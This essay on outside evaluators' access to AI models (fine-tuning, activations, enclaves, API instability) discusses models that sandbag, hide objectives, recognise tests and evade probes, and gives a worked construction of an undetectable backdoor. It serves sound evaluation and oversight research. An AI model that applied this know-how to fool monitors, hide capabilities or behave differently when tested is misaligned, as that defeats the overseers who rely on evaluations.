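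Suppose an evaluator asks a deployed model 200 questions about exploiting software flaws, and it answers 10 correctly and refuses the rest. If the helpful-only version answers 150 correctly, the refusals hid a substantial capability. If it attempts all 200 and gets 12 right, the refusals probably hid very little. A base model is a poor substitute because it continues text instead of following instructions, so it may do badly on questions whose answers it has learned.

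Checkpoints are more useful for following a change over time. For example, a model's rate of deception might fall late in training, just as the model starts to mention that it is being tested. The evaluator might then suspect that the model had learned to recognise tests, and could look more closely at the training between the checkpoints before and after the change.

Disabling the classifiers gives the cleanest comparison because the model's weights stay the same. If 20 of 100 prompts produce harmful answers with the classifiers off and one does with them on, the classifiers are stopping about 19 in 20 harmful answers. Every other variant in the table changes the model itself, so the evaluator has to consider what else changed.

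### Fine-tuning as a way to find hidden capabilities

Permission to fine-tune needs limits, much as the permitted relations between keys do. An attacker who can replace the secret key with one of their own learns nothing about the original. Similarly, an evaluator who can train a model without limit could teach it the capability they are looking for. Based on Daemen and Rijmen's objection, the evaluator could check whether the same training would give the capability to a model that never had it.

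Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the most direct test of what an evaluator can learn by fine-tuning a model. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, to try to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. This gave them 65 models, counting eight checkpoints from each method and one model that other researchers had released.

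They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which alter the model's weights or internal signals. Four of the six changed the weights, three by fine-tuning and one by pruning, which deletes some weights. The test used multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The results below are for the original model and the best checkpoint from five of the methods.

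| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

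The results for Representation Rerouting show that testing with prompts alone can be misleading. The method had the best overall unlearning score, 0.96 on a scale where 1 means perfect removal with no other damage, and the five prompt attacks recovered almost nothing. But tampering brought the model's score back to within four points of the original, so an evaluator with only the prompt attacks would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

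Fine-tuning did this in Che and colleagues' experiments with at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. A single update raised the scores of the best models from six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most resistant method, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble producing fluent text.

Some of the training text was biology papers, so fine-tuning could have taught the models the answers. But tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, and none of the unlearned models in the table ended up above that level. This looks more like recovery of old knowledge than new learning, although a model that has lost its knowledge of biology might learn more from the same papers than one that still has it. Fine-tuning a similar model that had never seen the material would be a better control.

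### Predicting and bounding what prompts can do

Fine-tuning an open model tests the threat directly, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not mention tampering attacks. Fine-tuning is less obviously useful for testing a model behind an API, where users can only send prompts, but it might still show how much a future prompt attack could recover. Engineers similarly test buildings under heavier loads than they expect them to carry.

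Fine-tuning did well as an upper estimate. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much on 64 of the 65 models. They repeated the comparison with a private attack from the UK's AI Security Institute, known only to the team members connected to the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

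Those five exceptions mean that the estimate is not a guarantee. It can also be far higher than what prompt attacks have achieved. For Representation Rerouting, tampering reached 66 percent and prompts only 28 percent, so a developer cannot tell from the higher figure whether the next prompt attack will reach 30 percent or 60. A developer who treated every such result as a likely failure would hold back models that users could never exploit in practice.

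Gentler forms of tampering were better for predicting how well prompt attacks would do. Results from pruning and from fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text correlated with the success of prompt attacks, though less strongly for the institute's attack. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the result of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks. Including tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. The attacks seem to exploit overlapping weaknesses, since three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their success.

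Che and colleagues also tested nine versions of the same Llama model for jailbreaks, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. Nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the results of tampering and those of the five prompt attacks, but tampering results did correlate with those of a private attack that works over several conversational turns.

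All these models derive from a single model with 8 billion parameters. The 65 unlearned models also include many checkpoints from the same training runs, so they are much less informative than 65 independent models would be. The results make a good case for letting evaluators fine-tune, but the 64-in-65 figure may not hold for a frontier model in 2026.

### Whether a finding holds for another version

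Related keys have an exact relation, and the attacker can calculate its effects. Biryukov and Khovratovich calculated from the structure of AES that a set of four messages would follow their pattern after the first round with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, and used this to plan the number of messages. With two versions of a language model, a developer can subtract one set of weights from the other, but nobody knows how to calculate the differences in behaviour from the result. The evaluator has to measure those differences, and can measure only the ones they think to test.

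How well a finding transfers from a helpful-only model to the deployed model depends on the kind of finding. If the helpful-only model can write working attack code, the deployed model probably can too, even if it refuses to, provided the two share most of their training. If the helpful-only model can't write the code, the deployed model still might be able to, because the developer may have split off the helpful-only version before later training that improved coding. Findings about propensities are the least safe to transfer. Training a model to refuse could also change how often it deceives users, and there is no general rule for the direction or size of that change.

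A variant's general abilities may also be damaged. After Gradient Difference, Che and colleagues' model scored 25 percent on the biology questions, but its score on a test of written answers had also fallen, from 0.78 to 0.13. An evaluator who saw only the biology result might attribute it to missing knowledge when it was partly due to general damage. Running the same harmless tasks on both versions would expose the damage. The developer should also say where in training the versions diverged, and the evaluator should repeat the most important tests on the version that users will get.

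Bellare and Kohno's two rules, each safe alone but unsafe together, suggest that a developer should consider what an evaluator could learn from two versions of a system together before granting access to both. For example, an evaluator who can query a system with its output classifier on and off can collect both the answers the classifier blocks and those it allows. With enough of these answers, the evaluator could train a copy of the classifier and attack the copy without any query limit.

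### A separate permission from adaptive queries

Choosing keys and choosing plaintexts are separate permissions, though lists of attack models often put related-key attacks last, as if they came one step above adaptive queries. Biham's results for LOKI89 show the effect of changing only the access to plaintexts. With two related keys, the attack needs about 65,000 messages under each key if the attacker chooses the plaintexts, and about 4 billion under each if the attacker only knows them.

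An evaluator can have a helpful-only model but be limited to a fixed list of prompts. This may be enough to measure a known capability with standard questions, since the model needs little persuasion to answer. But if the model fails because it misunderstood a question, the evaluator can't rephrase it. Another evaluator might have unlimited interactive access to the deployed system but no variants. They could test the safeguards thoroughly, but if every attack failed, they would learn little about what the model can do.

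## Access to weights and activations

The usefulness of white-box access depends on the evaluator's methods for using it. An evaluator who has a model's weights can run the model on any input and record every intermediate number, but nobody knows how to calculate from billions of weights what the model will do on inputs that no one has tried. Most of the evaluator's work therefore remains after obtaining the weights, whereas an attacker who learns a cipher's key can already decrypt the messages encrypted with it.

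### Cryptanalysis with the key in hand

Cryptographers sometimes attack a cipher whose key they already have. In a known-key distinguishing attack, which Lars Knudsen and Vincent Rijmen introduced in 2007, the attacker looks for a pattern that a random scrambling of messages would not show. Suppose the attacker wants a plaintext ending in 20 zero bits whose ciphertext also ends in 20 zero bits. If the cipher scrambled messages at random, each attempt would have about a one in a million chance of success. An attacker who can always find one within a thousand attempts has found a flaw. Knudsen and Rijmen published a known-key attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES.

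Such a flaw matters mainly when designers build a hash function from the cipher. It doesn't expose anyone's messages, because the key is secret in normal use. As in white-box evaluation, the attacker knows the whole function and checks whether it has some unwanted property. But the cryptographer can calculate how a random scrambling would behave and compare the cipher with it, while an evaluator has no such baseline for, say, how often an honest model's activations should look deceptive.

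Side channels are the closest match for activations. A side channel is information a device leaks while it computes, such as how long it takes or how much electricity it draws. Suppose a chip decrypts by raising a number to a secret exponent, 11, which is 1011 in binary. A simple chip starts with the number itself, for the leading 1. For each later bit it squares the result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by the original number. For 1011 it squares, then squares and multiplies, then squares and multiplies again. If a multiplication draws visibly more electricity than a squaring, an attacker with a meter can read the remaining bits, 0, 1 and 1, from a single decryption.

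Activations, like the values a side-channel attacker measures, are intermediate results that an ideal oracle would hide. The attacker's measurements are noisy, but the algorithm is public, so the attacker knows what each step of the computation means. An evaluator, by contrast, can have perfect measurements of a neural network without knowing what they mean.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

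*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators need white-box access even to a system that the public will only query. One reason is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can't show that none does. Someone who understood the computation inside the model could, in principle, predict its behaviour for whole classes of inputs.

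Another reason is that white-box attacks are more efficient. Many of them use gradients, which show how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries. With the weights, the attacker can calculate it in one backward pass through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as running the model a few times.

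Gradients save an attacker less with text than with images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The automated attack GCG uses gradients only to choose which replacement tokens to try. In the public contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, human attackers beat every challenge without seeing any weights, and so without gradients. Gradients are therefore a weaker argument for white-box access in a jailbreak test than in a test of an image classifier.

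Casper and colleagues give a better example, sycophancy, which is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An evaluator might worry that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. With queries alone, the evaluator can only collect examples and look for bias. With activations, they can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do it, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. In practice, a capable model will usually represent the politics a user has just stated, so the classifier will succeed, and the evaluator will still have to find out whether the model uses that information.

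They also want evaluators to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Evaluators can use training data to find where a fault came from, and internal test results to avoid repeating tests.

### Objections about security, cost and tools

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the more modest position that black-box access is the necessary minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, reflect how the system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access for audits that need more scrutiny, but the two differ on which audits those are.

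The main risk is that someone leaks or steals the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that evaluators can use white-box methods without having a copy of the weights. A developer could run the evaluator's analysis on its own servers through an API, which they call "de facto white-box" access. It could also host evaluators in a secure room. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities, which more than 300 inspectors carry out. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would add legal protection. They argue that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

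These measures cost money, and secure rooms require travel and supervision. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to design an API that is secure, flexible and comprehensive at once. They also say that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem. If the tools don't work, an evaluator with the weights may learn little more than one without them, and the developer will have taken the security risk for little benefit. Researchers can test this objection by planting a known fault in a model and comparing how often evaluators with and without the weights find it.

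### Auditing games with human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective (also reported in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API.

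The successful teams had access to the training data as well as the weights, and the data may have mattered more, although the result is often used to argue for white-box access. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that when interpretability tools helped in earlier rounds of this game, they helped the auditor trace the model's odd behaviour back to the training data. A fairer test would give one team only the weights and another only the data.

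Taylor and colleagues set a harder problem in their game on sandbagging, which means concealing a capability by deliberately underperforming. Two of their five models sandbagged unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to confuse the blue team. The blue team had the weights of all five models. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models.

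| Model | What it was | Confidence that it was sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It probably overstated its confidence, because to win it had to give sandbaggers at least a 90 percent chance of sandbagging and harmless models at most a 50 percent chance. The most embarrassing case was Yew, a copy of the small model the team was using as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing.

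Black-box methods did worst. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability often improved the harmless models as much as the sandbaggers. The red team had trained one model, Cedar, to imitate a weaker model's probabilities, so its mistakes looked like the weaker model's genuine mistakes. The blue team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

The white-box method was a probe, a simple classifier that the team trained to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones using a model's activations. Its scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tasks, but the team didn't trust the probe enough to act on them. The team had some reason for caution, because the probe also reacted to double negatives, a habit the red team had planted in Baobab and Oak to trigger it.

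Training was the most useful method. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct solution to a task raised its scores sharply, and the team changed its mind. Fine-tuning would also have raised Oak's score by about 35 points on the task it was sandbagging, but the team ran out of time. However, it also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on a science test. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving that a model was sandbagging.

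If anything, the rules favoured white-box methods, because the red team could train its models to fool black-box tests but not detectors that read activations. However, five models and one blue team are too few to give reliable success rates. Other audits have gone better against easier targets. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated agent caught three sabotaging models and cleared two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

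### Benchmarks with automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once, so researchers have replaced them with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

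| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Setting the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the first three tools did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often ignored these tools, or made the model begin its answer with words it would probably have used anyway. The same access added about 20 points more when an agent used it well.

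White-box tools did help on some models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in some models by training them on documents that described the behaviours. Among these models, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on those with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations to push the model in some direction. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

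A tool can also find the right evidence and still not help. One of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more readable features, found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. In response, the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

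The three best tools all need control over the raw text that the model continues, which many chat services don't allow, so the table doesn't show that an ordinary API is enough. An evaluator who had to choose between that control and access to activations should probably choose the control, though a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of activations.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) address the narrower question of how much a white-box tool adds to what the model will reveal anyway. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation. An auditing agent saw ten decisions,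 sometimes with the output of one white-box tool, and had to predict the rest.

Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The last term, I, is the information the tool gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If it is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), the tool can improve the best possible accuracy by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, the tool adds nothing. The bound applies to a perfect auditor, so a real one may still find the tool convenient.

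The experiments support this. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient-based tools gave a small but real improvement of 3 to 5 points in accuracy, while sparse autoencoders and several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. False explanations are the most important case for safety testing.

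The most encouraging result for activations comes from Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of a model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the first copy to put useful information into the description. In a rerun of the hidden-objective game in which auditors had no access to the training data, they found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

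That is a large relative improvement, and it doesn't depend on the training data. But the auditors still failed about six times out of seven, and the descriptions sometimes include details that are plainly false. Such errors are easy to check when they concern the conversation, but not when they concern the model's motives. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

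Results vary with the fault as well as the tool. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all the white-box tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how far any of these results apply to faults that arise naturally, because researchers planted the behaviours by training on narrow sets of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues add that such training may leave unusually readable traces in the activations. If so, the benchmarks make white-box tools look better than they would be in a real audit.

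### Evaluation awareness as a reason for deeper access

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access because models increasingly recognise tests. It proposes that evaluators look for this recognition inside the model and, where possible, suppress it.

Apollo's clearest evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from editing o3's chain of thought. In a project with OpenAI, researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, but not access to its weights or activations.

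Activations can help red-teamers detect when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Anthropic's tools have found signs of this evaluation awareness in models whose written reasoning never mentioned a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns connected with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An outside evaluator who can't suppress these patterns may report a lower rate of misbehaviour than the developer has already found.

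Apollo asks for at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with weaker safeguards and intermediate activations. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent. As a general rule, it wants outsiders to get the same kinds of access as internal evaluators unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

Apollo's business is testing models for deception, so it would benefit from these rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Parity seems the strongest part of the argument, because a developer that has already built a steering tool can't easily claim that the method is useless or impossible to provide.

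The technical claims need more caution. Apollo says that training can hide a signal in text more easily than one in activations. But Taylor and colleagues report that their red team caused a probe to err using only double negatives, and they cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade such detectors. Steering may also create the misbehaviour it is meant to reveal, just as honesty steering produced false confessions in AuditBench. An evaluator could check for this by applying random patterns of the same strength. If those cause as much misbehaviour, the increase from steering is weak evidence about evaluation awareness.

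### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors would escape any efficient inspector, even one with all the weights, so better tools can't find every fault. They gave two constructions, and each proof covers a different kind of inspector.

The signature-based backdoor in the bank's loan classifier can be added to any classifier. It relies only on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An inspector limited to queries can't tell the altered classifier from the original. An inspector with the weights still can't find a loan application on which the two differ, but might notice the signature checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise it.

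Their other construction survives full inspection. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

An honest trainer draws the lists of numbers g₁ to g_m at random and trains only the weights w₁ to w_m. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list k and chooses each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding one half inside the brackets reverses the sign of a cosine, so adding k to any input reverses the sign of the whole sum.

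With two hidden units, let k = (1, 1), g₁ = (0.3, 1.2) and g₂ = (−0.9, 0.4). Then g₁·k = 1.5 and g₂·k = −0.5. Take w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. For the input (1, 0), the sum is −0.31 + 1.62 = 1.31, so the network outputs "yes". Adding k changes the input to (2, 1) and the sum to 0.31 − 1.62 = −1.31, so the network outputs "no".

An inspector would soon find the pattern in two dimensions. In many dimensions, with a little noise added, no efficient method can distinguish these lists from truly random ones if certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the relevant problem is to find two points that are close together when the grid has many dimensions. This holds even if the inspector has the training data and sees the random numbers, because those numbers look random too.

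The assumption concerns lattices in general, so an algorithm that works only on lattices with special structure, like those behind some new encryption standards, would leave the proof intact. A fast algorithm for all lattices would remove the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for random ReLU networks that relies on a different assumption, about finding hidden patterns in random data, so progress on lattices wouldn't affect it directly.

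The proofs for white-box inspectors cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random features, whereas developers of language models train every layer. It is an open question whether the white-box backdoor could survive such training. Another weakness is that anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, and then use the backdoor on any input.

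The result shows that an evaluator can sometimes learn more from the training process than from the finished weights. The dishonest trainer interferes only with the random numbers used in training. If the evaluator supplied those numbers and the trainer proved that it had used them properly, this backdoor would be impossible. Producing such proofs still takes much more computation than the training, and Goldwasser and colleagues regard them as suitable mainly when a customer is renting computing power rather than expertise.

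### Providing activations without handing over the weights

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside evaluators' access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on each developer's discretion. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to address developers' fear of exposing trade secrets. The model would run on hardware that keeps its memory encrypted. A standard interface would give evaluators signals such as activations but not the weights. Controls on outgoing data would limit how much they could take away.

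The export limit is necessary because activations can reveal weights. Suppose part of a layer calculates 3a − 2b from two inputs. An evaluator who sees the output 3 for the inputs (1, 0) and −2 for (0, 1) has both weights. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each. An evaluator who could export unlimited activations could reconstruct all of them from 8,192 suitable examples. With a 10-megabyte limit, they could export less than a tenth of that layer, but could still export five million two-byte probe scores.

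Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, have tested the hardware part with a commercial model. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against private test prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Google didn't want to release the weights, and the evaluators didn't want Google to see the prompts, which could end up in training data. Both went into an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose owner can't read its memory. The procedure was roughly as follows:

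1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip signs a fingerprint of all the software running in it.
2. Both sides compare the fingerprint with the software they have agreed to use.
3. Google sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluators send in their encrypted prompts.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall results to the evaluators and shuts down.

Either side can hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts may call only approved functions that can't send data out. According to Trask and colleagues, this requires less than 5 percent extra computing.

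The enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers being independent of Google. A more cautious evaluator could insist on using another company's cloud.

The pilot also returned only overall scores, so it shows that a developer will put a commercial model into an enclave, but not that evaluators can do useful interpretability work there. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a system built with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that lets an auditor record activations and steer the model, but limits what can leave it. The ICML proposal likewise treats the encrypted hardware as ready for use, but its interface for activations still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*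 (2026) finds the same gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

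## Where a model API differs from a cryptographic oracle

In all the attack models, the attacker queries an oracle, which answers every permitted query correctly and does nothing else. A model API differs from this in at least six ways. The model behind it may change during a test, some queries may go unanswered, and the answers may depend on who seems to be asking. The provider can read the tests, an agent under test can affect the outside world, and part of the system's design is usually secret.

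### Whether the function stays fixed

In a security game, the challenger draws one key and uses it until the game ends, so the attacker can combine answers from any point in the game. The oracle's answers may still be random. For example, ElGamal gives a different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same message, but the probability of each ciphertext stays the same throughout the game.

A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, which an evaluator can allow for by repeating prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times with different random seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed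 with the overall verdict 92.5 percent of the time. Most of the instability came from borderline requests. Llama's verdicts varied on 89 percent of the copyright requests, but on none of the 15 about self-harm.

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The software divides every logit by the temperature, T, before converting the logits to probabilities. Suppose a model can begin its answer with a refusal, which has a logit of 4, or with compliance, which has a logit of 0. At T = 1 it complies about once in 56 attempts. At T = 0.5 it complies about once in 3,000, so an evaluator who sends 500 prompts at the lower temperature will probably never see it comply. If the provider changes the temperature during a test, the evaluator is no longer measuring the same system.

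At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should get identical answers. In Larsen's tests, 5 to 12 percent of requests still got different verdicts at temperature 0, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Rounding probably caused the rest. A computer that keeps four significant digits rounds after each step, so it calculates (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1000 but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1001. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Willison, 2025) describes how this affects a model API, following research by the company Thinking Machines. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with demand. The batch size affects how the software carries out its sums, and a tiny difference in the result can change which token it picks. Thinking Machines published code that gives the same result for any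 batch size.

Batching seems to have little effect on safety tests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports no overall effect on refusals, in an experiment that could detect a change of 4.7 percentage points. A few individual answers did flip, more often towards unsafe ones, and these flips disappeared with code that is insensitive to batch size. An evaluator who finds a rare failure may therefore be unable to reproduce it, even with identical settings.

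### Silent updates and substituted models

Repeating a prompt doesn't help if the provider has replaced the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. These fluctuate between requests, so the team looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

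Each endpoint changed about 0.86 times per year on average, which gives it about a 7 percent chance of changing during a month-long test. The providers never confirmed any of the changes. Two replied to the researchers' questions but declined to give details.

In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and Chauvin and colleagues put its cost at 14 cents per endpoint per year. The method uses log-probabilities, which gives evaluators another reason to ask for them. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter returned them. However, a test that sends only "x" would probably miss a change to a classifier that screens for dangerous biology.

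A version name doesn't reliably identify the model that is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI published 40 pages of safety results for GPT-5 without specifying which of the dated versions on its API it had tested.

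| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes safety results with figures | 7 |
| Names the tested model by a fixed version that customers can call | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets outsiders check that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

Some providers may also answer part of their traffic with a cheaper model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares answers from an API with answers from a reference copy of the model:

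distance = (match rate within the reference) + (match rate within the API) − 2 × (match rate between them).

For example, suppose the reference copy answers "yes" 90 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the API answers "yes" 60 percent of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two API answers match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. Identical models would have a distance of 0. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. In the summer of 2024, they found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released.

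A difference doesn't prove that a provider is cheating, because honest providers use different temperatures, hidden system prompts and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allowed for such differences and retested two earlier methods, one by Gao and colleagues and the *Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). With 200 requests, neither method could detect a provider that sent 10 percent of requests to a similar but cheaper model.

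The researchers' own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. It adjusts for a temperature shift that affects all the answers, then counts those that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and raised false alarms in at most 7 percent of audits of honest endpoints. In one of the other settings, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, it detected nothing. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model.

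The clearest evidence of model substitution comes from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. The resellers' version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 84 percent for Google's own. Scores for harmful output at the resellers' endpoints ranged from below the official figure to nearly twice as high. A red-teamer who uses such a service could therefore blame a developer for another model's failure, or clear a model that was never tested.

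An identifier for the deployed model would solve part of the problem. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents. With a closed model, customers would still have to trust the provider to report the right hash. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) see promise in trusted hardware, which can sign a statement of what it is running. The enclaves in Trask and colleagues' pilot are hardware of this kind. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers give cryptographic evidence, without revealing the model, that they ran the computation honestly.

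### Whether every query gets an answer

In the strongest chosen-ciphertext game, the decryption oracle refuses only one query, the challenge ciphertext, and everyone knows this rule before the game starts. A model API may refuse queries for reasons the evaluator has to guess.

Independent testers ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. When its classifiers flag a restricted request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in an index run by the company Artificial Analysis. The company included the older model's answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two sets of results, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

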